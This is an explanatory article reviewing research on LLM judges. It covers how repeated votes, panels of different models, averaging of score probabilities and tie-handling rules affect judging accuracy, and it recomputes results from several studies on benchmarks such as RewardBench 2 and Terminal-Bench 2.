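| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.6 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.1 | +2.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.5 | +4.0 |

The judges that gained the most made most of that gain within three to five votes, and Peng and colleagues recommend that range as a starting point. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, became slightly more accurate with three votes, then less accurate with every two votes added after that. To explain this, the researchers split its rubric lines by how often the nine runs were right. On 80.2% of the lines, most runs were right, and voting pushed accuracy towards 100%. On the other 19.8%, most runs were wrong, and accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote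 to 6.5% with three, 4.4% with five, 2.4% with seven and 0.0% with nine.

The binomial formula predicts this pattern, but the 0% and 100% in the final column follow from how Peng and colleagues sorted the lines. They used the same nine runs for sorting and for voting, so the nine-vote majority is by definition wrong on every line where fewer than five runs were correct, and correct on every other line. A judge that flipped a coin on every line would produce the same final column.

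The 10.5% is better evidence, because if a coin-flipping judge's lines were sorted in the same way, the group with mostly wrong verdicts would still be right about 36% of the time on a single vote. GPT-OSS-120B was far below that, so most of its errors in this group repeated from run to run. The sorting is less reliable for lines the judge gets right about half the time. A line it gets right 55% of the time would land in the "usually wrong" group 38% of the time. Sorting the lines with one set of runs and voting with another would remove the problem.

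Between seven and nine votes, balanced accuracy on these lines fell by 2.3 points, but plain accuracy fell by at most half a point, which is less than one rubric line. Plain accuracy with nine votes is 80.2%, the share of lines that most runs judged correctly. With seven votes it could not have been higher than 80.7%, even if every line in the larger group had been judged correctly.

Balanced accuracy gives more weight to each line with the rarer verdict. In the full benchmark, the coding logs satisfy 698 rubric lines and fail 145. A fifth of that leaves about 29 failed lines, spread over four categories that count equally in the score. In a category with seven failed lines, one changed verdict on a failed line moves the overall score by 1/7 × 1/2 × 1/4, or about 1.8 points. The decline of GPT-OSS-120B may therefore come from changed verdicts on one or two lines, and so may part of the gain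 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. All six judges gained from three votes, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its exact size.

On the same subset, changing the prompt had larger effects than voting. A stricter prompt that told the judge to accept only explicit and complete compliance raised the coding-log score of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and that of GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5, but lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. These changes have the same uncertainty about rare lines, but the stricter prompt required no extra calls.

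### Three rounds against seven in speech evaluation

*Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition with Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3-32B, an open model, to judge whether a speech recogniser's transcript has the same meaning as the correct one. The test set had 40 utterances in English, 40 in Mandarin and 40 that mix the two. Thirty people marked each transcript as equivalent or not, and their average was the reference score.

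In this experiment, a round is two calls with the transcripts in opposite orders, and its verdict is "equivalent" only if both calls return that verdict. The researchers compared one round with majority votes over three, five and seven rounds. They measured Pearson correlation with the human averages instead of accuracy, because a human average of, say, 0.6 has no single correct verdict to match. The correlation was 0.8543 for one round and 0.8628 for three. Five and seven rounds both had lower correlations than three overall, although five had the highest on the English set.

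The evidence that seven rounds are worse than three is weak. The gain from one round to three is 0.0085, while the three-round judge's correlation varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.025 to 0.029 on each set of 40 utterances. Averaging over five runs and 120 utterances makes the comparison more reliable, but differences this small could still be due to chance.

Extra rounds are also likely to push the verdicts toward "not equivalent". Suppose each call returns "equivalent" with probability p, whichever order the transcripts are in. A round returns it with probability p², which exceeds one half only if p is above 0.71. As rounds accumulate, the majority becomes "not equivalent" for every transcript with a lower p, including those that the judge would accept on 60% or 70% of single calls. If people mostly accept such transcripts, more rounds will move the judge's verdicts away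 from theirs.

### Eight scores per answer on RewardBench 2

In *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, Lail (2026) reports a gain of almost ten points. Lail excluded the benchmark's questions with several equally good answers, leaving 1,753 items with one right answer among four: 495 on staying focused on the question, 475 on facts, 441 on safety, 183 on mathematics and 159 on following precise instructions.

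The judge, GPT-5.4, read the question and one answer at a time, wrote a short explanation and gave a score from 1 to 10. In the baseline it scored each of the four answers once. In the repeated version it scored each answer eight times, making 32 scores per question, and Lail averaged each answer's eight scores rather than taking a majority vote. The answer with the highest average won, and a question with a tie for first place counted as wrong.

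Scoring each answer eight times instead of once raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, though gains were already shrinking after three scores. The cost rose about fivefold rather than eightfold, because the service can return eight outputs for one request and charges for the input only once.

Much of this gain comes from breaking ties, which always counted as errors. With single scores from 1 to 10, good answers often receive the same number, and 353 items, about 20%, ended in a tie. Averaging eight scores cut the number of ties to 77. The share of items on which a wrong answer won outright rose from about 8% to about 14%, but ties became right decisions more often than wrong ones.

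A different tie rule would shrink the gain. If every tie were between the right answer and one wrong answer, and a coin flip settled it, the baseline would score about 82% and the eight-score average about 84%, a gain of roughly two points. That is close to the most favourable assumption for the single scores. The gain would be larger if some ties involved three answers, or only wrong ones. The judge's ability to tell answers apart therefore improved by somewhere between a small amount and the reported 9.8 points. Later work can settle how much by recording which answers tied.

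The result at temperature 0 supports the same conclusion. Lail still found a gain of 4.6 points, even though repeated calls should give nearly the same score each time. One different score out of eight is enough to break a tie between two answers.

The results for cheaper models need the same caution. Eight scores from GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2% at 1.2 times the baseline cost, and eight from GPT-5.4 nano reached 71.4% at 0.4 times. The baseline, single scores from GPT-5.4, reached 71.7%, but every tie counted against it, which makes the cheaper models look like better value. A fair comparison at equal cost would let GPT-5.4 break ties, for example by scoring only the tied answers a second time.

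Lail also switched off the model's reasoning mode in every condition, so the study does not establish how much repeated scoring would help a judge that reasons at length. The spread of a judge's eight scores was a poor guide to its errors, with a correlation of only −0.13 between spread and correctness. Adding one sentence to the prompt about what matters in each category, such as whether a mathematical argument is valid, raised accuracy by 3.0 points with almost no extra computation. Combining that sentence with eight scores brought accuracy to 83.6%.

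Before this experiment, *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) trained models to reason about a mathematical solution and then answer yes or no on whether it was correct. At test time, the researchers averaged the probability of "yes" over as many as 32 sampled chains of reasoning.

### What separates the large gains from the null results

Repetition can only help on items that a single call leaves undecided, and some experiments contain far more of these than others. GPT-5.4 left a fifth of RewardBench 2 items tied after one round of scoring. In the contract study, three of the four models gave the same label on at least 29 of 30 identical requests.

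Forced choice and scoring also start from different accuracy on items where the judge has no preference. A judge that must choose between two answers is right on half of these items with a single verdict, and voting adds nothing on average. If a judge instead gives both answers the same score and ties count as wrong, its accuracy on these items starts at 0%. Further scores then raise it to about 50%, even if they only break the ties at random. Part of the gain from repeated scoring is therefore accuracy that a forced choice would have had from its first verdict.

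When repeated calls give different verdicts, voting improves accuracy only if it corrects more verdicts than it spoils. GPT-5.6 Terra's verdicts on contracts varied more than those of the other models, but voting spoiled almost as many as it corrected. On coding logs, voting corrected more verdicts than it spoiled for five of the six judges, even with nine votes. The length of the logs may explain this, since a judge can miss a relevant line among tens of thousands of tokens on one reading and find it on the next. Such an oversight is less likely to recur than a misunderstanding of the rubric, but Peng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

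The number of possible verdicts also matters. On ProcessBench, where wrong votes can scatter over several steps, Kim and colleagues found that voting raised QwQ-32B-Preview's score by more than 20 points. But the model's finished release gained far less from the same vote because its single verdicts were already much better.

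## Errors that extra verdicts share

Voting cannot correct a mistake that a judge repeats on every call. How soon extra verdicts stop helping therefore depends on how much of the judge's error stays the same from call to call.

### Noise and shared error

Suppose people rate an answer 7 out of 10, while a judge's scores for it average 5.5 over a very large number of calls. Single scores scatter around 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The scatter is noise. The gap of 1.5 points is shared error, because every call contains it. The expected squared error of the mean of k scores is

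1.5² + 1²/k.

The typical error (the square root of this) is 1.80 points for one score, 1.58 for the mean of four and 1.52 for the mean of sixteen. Averaging sixteen scores removes almost all the noise, but averaging more cannot bring the error below 1.5.

A judge is too harsh on some items and too generous on others, so the error its scores share varies from item to item. If B is the variance of this shared error and W the variance of the noise in each score, the mean of k scores for an item has error variance B + W/k. The errors of any two scores for the same item have correlation ρ = B / (B + W).

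The same reasoning covers any k verdicts whose errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ between every pair. Their sum has k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives

variance of the mean = (σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

With independent errors, the mean of n verdicts would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

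which never exceeds 1/ρ. For correct-or-incorrect verdicts, a wrong verdict counts as 1 and a right one as 0, and ρ for repeated calls is the correlation that two calls per item can estimate.

| Correlation ρ | 3 verdicts | 9 verdicts | 32 verdicts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | none |
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.80 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

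Two panels with the same effective number can differ in how often the majority is right, because the effective number only measures how much the average varies. Suppose three judges grade ten items, and judge A is wrong on items 1 and 2, judge B on 1 and 3, and judge C on 1 and 4. Each is 80% accurate, and the majority is wrong only on item 1, so the panel scores 90%. If B is instead wrong on 2 and 3, and C on 1 and 3, each judge is still 80% accurate and each pair still shares one mistake, so ρ is 0.375 and n_eff is 1.7 in both cases. But the majority is now wrong on items 1, 2 and 3, so the panel scores 70%, which is worse than any of its members.

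### Repeated calls and different judges

Repeated calls to one judge can be highly correlated. In Liu's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0.2 had a correlation (ρ) of 0.98 between its votes on one task, so five votes were equivalent to about 1.02 independent votes. Llama 3.1-8B at temperature 2.0 had a ρ of 0.23 on another task, so five votes were equivalent to 2.6 independent ones.

Two different judges make correlated errors only to the extent that both do badly on the same items, so a second model can add information that a second call to the first model cannot. In Yagubyan's study, for example, switching judges changed some verdicts that 50 votes from one judge had settled.

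### Nine models, about two votes

The natural remedy for shared error is a panel of different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0 on 1,000 items from each of four test sets. Three of the sets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, have labels from 100 people per item, and the majority label counts as the correct answer. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations. The fourth set is RewardBench.

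| Test set | Best single judge (%) | Panel of nine (%) | Simulated independent panel (%) | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8 | 72.0 | 94.0 | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 84.2 | 77.7 | 91.7 | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2 | 88.7 | 96.3 | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 95.5 | 92.7 | 99.5 | 1.99 |

For the simulation on the first three sets, Kohli measured how often each model gave each label, separately for items with low, medium and high disagreement among people. The simulated judges had the same error rates but made their mistakes independently. On MNLI, the simulation predicted 94% accuracy, 22 points above the real panel. All nine real judges were wrong on the same 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

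A real panel is unlikely to approach the simulated 94%, because the simulation treats all items in a disagreement band as equally hard for a given judge. Real judges find some items easy and others nearly impossible. The comparison with the best single judge is more useful in practice. The panel scored 0.2 points higher than that judge on one test set and 2.5 to 6.5 points lower on the other three.

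However, Kohli needed the reference labels to identify the best judge. The panel's average member was right on about 67.5% of MNLI items, so the panel beat a randomly chosen member by about 4.5 points. This helps explain why earlier work was more favourable to panels. In 2024, Verga and colleagues found that panels of smaller, diverse models beat single large judges on six datasets, but Kohli says they compared panels with the average judge rather than the best one.

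Doubtful reference labels could also make judges appear to share errors. When people split almost evenly on an item, several sensible judges may all miss the majority label. Two of Kohli's results suggest that this explains only part of the correlation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli also drew ten human labels independently at random for each item, so any correlation between their errors comes from ambiguous items. Ten human labels were worth 5.8 independent votes on MNLI, which implies a correlation of about 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the models.

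Such numbers depend on the items as well as the judges. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same point about reliability coefficients. In its example, a coefficient of 0.52 largely reflects the responses being scored, since an error-free scorer would get the same value on them.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

Models from the same developer had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different developers, with a difference of 0.047 on MNLI. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each developer lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93.

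Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Every judge received the same prompt in each test, so Kohli did not measure the effect of giving different prompts to different judges or calls.

Using more accurate models may not reduce shared errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong and found that more accurate models were more likely to share errors. One possible reason is that these models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are on the same hard or badly labelled ones.

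Shared mistakes can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a question-answering test, a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. When models were wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 blind guessers would be right about 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure would not show that the panel knew almost all the answers.

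Giving better judges more weight does little to correct shared errors. In Kohli's study, weighting each vote by the judge's measured accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2% on MNLI and left its accuracy on the other three test sets unchanged to one decimal place.

Adding more models does not help much. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three language-inference tasks. The models shared so many errors that their combined verdicts were worth only 1.97 to 2.23 independent votes. When the goal was to match the full spread of human opinion on each item instead of the majority label, the 32 models did as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people.

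### Voting and debate among small models

In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 open models with at most 14 billion parameters as judges. The judges saw a reference answer and decided whether a solution to a mathematics, science or general reasoning question was correct. The researchers then tried all ten possible panels of three from the five most accurate judges.

The best of ten panels, made up of Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, was right on 89.61% of 64,824 verdicts. Phi-4 alone was right on 89.55%. The 0.06-point difference is about half the standard error of either figure, and choosing the best of ten panels tends to exaggerate any gain, so there is no real evidence that making three times as many calls improved accuracy. If the three judges had made independent mistakes, their majority would have been right about 96.8% of the time.

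Some of the shared error may come from the reference labels. A program produced them by comparing final answers, and the researchers say it may misread some mathematical formatting. Any resulting wrong label would make every correct verdict on that item count as an error.

Laddha and colleagues also let three judges debate. Each judge gave a verdict, then criticised the others' reasoning and revised its own verdict for up to five rounds. A majority vote settled any remaining disagreement. Three copies of Qwen3-4B reached 87.04%, 0.77 points below one copy working alone. The best debate between different models reached 84.52%, 3.29 points below its strongest member. The researchers suggest that a binary verdict gives the judges little to discuss, so a judge that is confident but wrong can persuade one that was right. They tested only one debate procedure, and others may work better.

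### Judges built in different ways

Even if judges from different developers share mistakes, a judge with a different design might make different ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The decision models were Perplexity's Decider and Jev, the system from the contract study. The language models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five judged the same 5,003 pairs of a response and a rubric criterion, taken from seven benchmarks with human labels.

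The researchers selected Jev's 84 most confident errors, 12 from each of seven test sets with graded criteria. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). To allow for general habits such as harsh grading, the researchers checked how often each model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label, which predicted a repeat rate of 50.3%. For the Decider's most confident errors, the models repeated its answer in 86.5% of verdicts, compared with a predicted 47.9%.

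More reasoning did not remove the shared errors. Rao and Callison-Burch reran the language models at high reasoning effort, which used 46% more reasoning tokens than medium effort for DeepSeek, 77% more for Luna and nearly three times as many for Gemini. Each model's overall accuracy changed by at most half a point. On Jev's 84 confident errors, the models repeated its wrong answer in 245 of 252 verdicts (97.2%). More expensive models from the same three developers repeated it in 94.8% of verdicts. The experiment did not test any language model with reasoning switched off or above the high setting.

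Some of these may not be real errors, because people had disagreed about the label on 62 of the 72 confident errors that came from test sets with several raters. HealthBench, a set of medical chatbot replies, provides stronger evidence of shared errors. The physicians had all agreed on the label for 11 of the 12 confident errors that the researchers sampled there, and the language models still repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with the 10 expected from their general habits.

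Missing information could explain part of the pattern. ELLIPSE is a set of essays by English learners that trained raters graded on five levels. They gave one of the top two levels 36% of the time, but Jev and the three language models did so at most 4.2% of the time. The raters may have been comparing the essays with those of other learners, while the judges had only the written description of each level. If so, extra verdicts from the same description would repeat the same harsh grades. Rao and Callison-Burch proposed this as one possible explanation but did not test it.

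A panel that took the middle grade from the three language models never did significantly better than the most accurate judge on any test set, at any reasoning effort. The panel gave the same wrong answer as Jev on 82 of the 84 confident errors in the main runs, and on all 84 at high effort.

### Which differences between judges help

A panel can improve on its best member if the members are wrong on different items, as in the example of three 80% judges reaching 90%. The evidence gives little reason to expect judges to err on different items just because they have different developers or designs. Varying a single judge's prompt did not reliably help either, in the contract study or in Liu's test of random wordings.

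The Decider is a partial exception. With its best question format, it matched the human grade on 51.0% of ELLIPSE items, compared with 14% to 30% for the language models, and it did not repeat the usual pattern of shared errors there. Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain why. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated assistant replies, it scored 63.1%, against the language models' 39% to 55%. Its training data include human ratings from HelpSteer2, which gave it information about the raters that the other judges lacked. But its score was only 3.1 points higher than the 60.0% obtained by always guessing the most common grade.

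The best evidence that mixing judges can help comes from choosing them by their measured errors. Li and colleagues compared panels of five and seven models on their three language-inference tasks and on a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. In every case, some panel was both more accurate and more diverse than a panel of the most accurate individual models. Swapping at most two members raised accuracy by 0.10 to 1.10 points. The removed models ranked between 1st and 6th in individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The most accurate models made many of the same mistakes, so a weaker model with different mistakes helped the panel more.

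These gains are measured against a panel of the top models, which may itself be worse than the best single judge. Finding the right swap also takes labelled items, and because the panel is picked from many possible ones, a gain of a point or less could shrink on new items.

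## Averaging scores, using probabilities and handling ties

Majority voting is only one aggregation rule, and different rules applied to the same calls can produce different curves.

### Four rules applied to three calls

Suppose a judge compares answers A and B three times. In each call it writes its reasoning and then gives each answer a score from 1 to 5. Some services return the probability of each possible score along with the text. In this example, the judge always prints the most likely score.

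| Call | Score for A | Score for B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 (90%) or 4 (10%) | 3 (90%) or 4 (10%) | A |
| 2 | 3 (60%) or 4 (40%) | 4 (60%) or 3 (40%) | B |
| 3 | 3 (60%) or 4 (40%) | 4 (60%) or 3 (40%) | B |

- **Majority vote.** B has the higher printed score in two calls out of three, so B wins.
- **Mean score.** A's printed scores average (5 + 3 + 3)/3 = 3.67 and B's average (3 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3.67, a tie.
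- **Vote weighted by token probability.** Each vote counts for the probability of the two scores behind it. A gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from the first call, while B gets 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 from each of the others, or 0.72. A wins narrowly.
- **Expected score.** Each printed score gives way to its average under the judge's own probabilities. A's first score becomes 5 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 4.9. Over the three calls A averages 3.90 and B 3.43, so A wins clearly.

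Majority voting picks A after one call and B after three, while the expected score picks A both times. The expected score is therefore right only if A is the better answer. Which rule works best depends on whether the information that majority voting discards helps identify the right answer. The mean score treats a two-point gap as twice as much evidence as a one-point gap. Weighting by probability helps only if the judge tends to give higher probabilities to correct verdicts than to wrong ones.

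### Mean against mode

The mode of a judge's score distribution is its most likely score, which is what the judge gives at temperature 0. The mean is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two on scoring single answers, comparing pairs and ranking lists. The mean did better in 92 of 120 cases. The judges were models from 2023 and 2024. Because the cases overlap in models and data, they are weaker evidence than 120 independent cases would be.

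They also found that asking the judge to reason before its verdict narrows the distribution, often so much that performance drops, though there were exceptions when the judge compared pairs. To see how the distribution can narrow, suppose a judge that doesn't reason puts 60% on a score of 4 and 40% on 5, for an expected score of 4.4. With reasoning, 60% of its chains might lead to a firm 4 and 40% to a firm 5. The average over many chains is still 4.4, but a single chain gives exactly 4 or 5. The uncertainty now appears in the differences between chains instead of the score token's probabilities, so only repeated calls can reveal it.

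Wang and colleagues did not repeat the reasoning runs, so their result does not show whether averaging several chains would have recovered the loss. But it suggests that expected scores will help a judge less if it reasons first.

### The expected score in LLM-as-a-Verifier

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, built a judging method around the expected score. The judge reads a task and two attempts at it, analyses both, and gives each a score on a 20-level scale. The levels are letters, because the method needs the probability of each level as a separate token. An attempt τ at task x then receives

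R(x, τ) = (1 / CK) × the sum, over C criteria, K evaluations and G score levels, of p(v_g) × φ(v_g).

Here v_g is a score token, p(v_g) is the probability the judge assigns to it after reading the task, criterion and attempt, and φ(v_g) is the number the token stands for. The sum over score levels is the expected score for one call. The rest of the formula averages this expected score over repeated calls and over criteria, which are separate questions about the same attempt.

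The main test used 200 attempts at tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark in which agents work through a computer's command line and hidden tests check whether they succeeded. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which returns the probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens. Pairwise accuracy is how often a successful attempt gets a higher score than a failed attempt at the same task, so a tie counts as an error.

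Continuous scoring, which uses the judge's expected score, was 74.7% accurate with one evaluation and 77.5% accurate with sixteen, and it produced no ties. Conventional "discrete" scoring, which uses only the judge's most likely score, tied on 26.7% of pairs with one evaluation and 5.5% with sixteen. Kwok and colleagues report that a single continuous evaluation matched sixteen discrete ones.

That last comparison depends on how ties are scored. If sixteen discrete evaluations score about 74.7% and leave 5.5% of pairs tied, flipping a coin for each tie would raise their accuracy to about 77.4%. That is well above the accuracy of one continuous evaluation and practically equal to that of sixteen continuous evaluations.

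### How much of the gain is tie-breaking

A second experiment provides enough data to separate the two effects. GPT-5.5's token probabilities are not available, so the researchers had it write its reasoning and then passed that reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which supplied the expected scores. They compared these scores with averages of GPT-5.5's own scores from 1 to 10. The coin-flip column below adds half the tie rate to the discrete accuracy.

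| Evaluations | Discrete accuracy (%) | Discrete ties (%) | Discrete with coin flips (%) | Continuous accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | 10.9 | 80.4 | 80.1 |
| 2 | 76.3 | 9.1 | 80.9 | 80.5 |
| 4 | 77.6 | 7.0 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| 8 | 78.4 | 5.8 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| 16 | 79.1 | 5.0 | 81.6 | 81.2 |

Repetition raises the discrete judge's accuracy by about 1.3 points when ties are broken by coin flip, compared with 4.2 points when they are not. Roughly 70% of the apparent gain therefore came from tie-breaking, the same effect that inflated Lail's result on RewardBench 2. With coin flips, the continuous scores have no advantage at any number of evaluations. This doesn't prove that token probabilities are worthless, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is a different model and may have lost some of GPT-5.5's judgment while adding finer scores. Still, anyone who has to pick one of two attempts can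 break ties at random at no extra cost.

The gain from a finer scale has a similar problem. Accuracy rose from 73.1% at G = 1 to 77.5% at G = 20. G probably counts how many of the likeliest score tokens enter the sum, since a scale with one level could not rank anything. Kwok and colleagues explain the rise by a higher signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average score gap between successful and failed attempts divided by the standard deviation of that gap. The ratio went from 0.775 to 0.799. If the gaps were normally distributed, those ratios would give accuracies of 78.1% and 78.8%, a gain of 0.7 points against the 4.4 measured. Most of the improvement must have another source, and fewer ties is a plausible one.

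Expected scores can still be informative about a particular pair of attempts. In one task, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. The successful attempt waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. The failed attempt added indexes to a copy of the database and took its reference output from there, so it never checked its query against the original on the real database. Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed the flaw but often described it as minor. The researchers ran each scoring method 100 times on this pair.

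| Scoring method | Successful attempt higher | Tie | Failed attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Breaking ties with coin flips would bring the discrete judge to 56 out of 100, so the expected score is clearly better for a single call. With more calls, the discrete judge could become the more accurate of the two. It never ranked the failed attempt higher, so its average is right if even one verdict isn't a tie. If calls are independent, sixteen of them would include such a verdict 87% of the time, and flipping a coin in the remaining cases would bring accuracy to about 94%. These figures come from one pair, chosen as an illustration.

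### When a tie is a possible verdict

In all these pairs one attempt was better, so a tie always meant the judge had failed to decide. In other tasks the two answers may be equally good, so the judge needs a third verdict, "same".

Letting a judge answer "same" can reduce position bias. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) showed several judges 336 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations that people had rated as equal, with each pair in both orders. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to choose, it picked the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times. With "same" available, it picked the first 220 times, the second 199 times and "same" 253 times. Excluding ties, the excess for the first position fell from 14.6% of verdicts to 5.0%. The paper gives the second figure as 3.1% because it includes ties in the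 total. Two other judges, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.1, had almost no position bias even without the "same" option.

However, the wording of the prompt strongly affects how often a judge returns "same". Across three prompts that asked for essentially the same comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash returned "same" on 12.4%, 21.3% and 37.6% of verdicts. A majority vote keeps whatever tendency the prompt produces, and adding votes makes the result more consistent without removing that tendency.

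The way ties are counted also affects results from human votes. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models, the median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of models and 21.1% for closely matched pairs. For a fairly close pair (the 10th percentile), the measured lead of one model over the other was 0.133 with ties dropped, 0.105 with each tie counted as half a vote for both sides, and 0.093 with ties counted against one side. Detecting the lead reliably would take 186, 300 and 385 votes, respectively.

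### A calibrated rule for three verdicts

Dadkhahi and colleagues replace the majority vote with a small statistical model, fitted to some items with known labels. (A version of the paper is in the programme of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.) It builds on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives each competitor a strength and derives the chance of a win from the difference in strength. Davidson later added ties. In the form given by *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), the probabilities that i wins, j wins or they tie are in proportion to

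e^(s_i), e^(s_j) and ν × e^((s_i + s_j)/2),

where s_i and s_j are the strengths and ν controls how common ties are. Dividing all three by e^((s_i + s_j)/2) leaves e^u, e^(−u) and ν, with u equal to half the difference in strength.

The calibrated rule estimates u and ν for each pair from the judge's votes. Suppose n calls produce n_A votes for A, n_B for B and n_0 for "same". Then

s = ½ ln[(n_A + 1) / (n_B + 1)] and t = ln[(n_0 + 1) / (n + 1)].

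The margin s measures how far the votes for A or B lean to one side, and t rises with the share of ties. In the model, u = βs and ν = e^(η₀ + γt), and the probabilities of A, B and a tie are e^u, e^(−u) and ν, each divided by their sum. Every pair in a task has the same β, η₀ and γ.

The final verdict is the one with the lowest expected error, where confusing A with B counts as an error of 2 and any mistake involving a tie counts as 1. The verdict is therefore whichever of A or B has a probability above one half, or a tie if neither does. The table applies this rule to three sets of twelve votes, with illustrative values β = 1, η₀ = 1 and γ = 0.5.

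| Votes for A, B, same | Majority vote | P(A) | P(B) | P(tie) | Calibrated verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 1, 0 | A | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.21 | A |
| 7, 5, 0 | A | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.27 | tie |
| 6, 1, 5 | A | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.43 | tie |

The 7–5 split becomes a tie because the margin is narrow. The last row is also a tie, despite its wide margin, because too many votes were for "same". On a task where real ties are rare, the fitted η₀ would be lower and both verdicts could be A.

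To fit the parameters, the researchers order the verdicts as B, tie, A. For each item, they compare the model's cumulative probabilities with the label by adding the squared error in P(B) to the squared error in P(B) + P(tie). This sum changes smoothly with the parameters, unlike the number of wrong verdicts, so standard optimisation methods can minimise it.

### Results against majority voting

The tests used two translation sets and answer pairs from the six domains of RewardBench 2. Each translation label was the majority of six human ratings. In RewardBench 2, an accepted answer beat a rejected one, and two accepted or two rejected answers tied. Half the calls for each pair showed the two options in reverse order. The researchers calibrated on a random 5% of each test set (about 25 to 92 items) and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The table gives the accuracy of Gemini 2.5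 Flash in percent.

| Task | Ties among labels | Majority, 4 votes | Majority, 12 votes | Calibrated, 4 votes | Calibrated, 12 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 23.7 | 44.2 | 46.7 | 51.0 | 51.6 |
| Chinese to English | 18.3 | 51.5 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 60.7 |
| Factuality | 53.3 | 45.0 | 42.4 | 53.6 | 56.6 |
| Focus | 49.5 | 62.9 | 62.6 | 68.5 | 72.5 |
| Mathematics | 49.8 | 65.8 | 63.5 | 70.9 | 72.3 |
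| Precise instructions | 50.0 | 55.6 | 53.0 | 57.2 | 60.5 |
| Safety | 49.8 | 65.0 | 63.0 | 69.1 | 72.3 |
| Ties | 71.6 | 84.4 | 84.2 | 90.5 | 91.8 |

Going from four votes to twelve lowered the accuracy of majority voting on all six RewardBench 2 tasks and raised the accuracy of the calibrated rule on all eight tasks. The calibrated rule's gains mostly levelled off at around twelve votes. With gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-next-80b as judges, it beat majority voting by 5 to 21 points at twelve votes on the RewardBench 2 tasks. The size of the advantage is a little uncertain because another table in the paper gives Gemini 58.6% instead of 60.5% on precise instructions.

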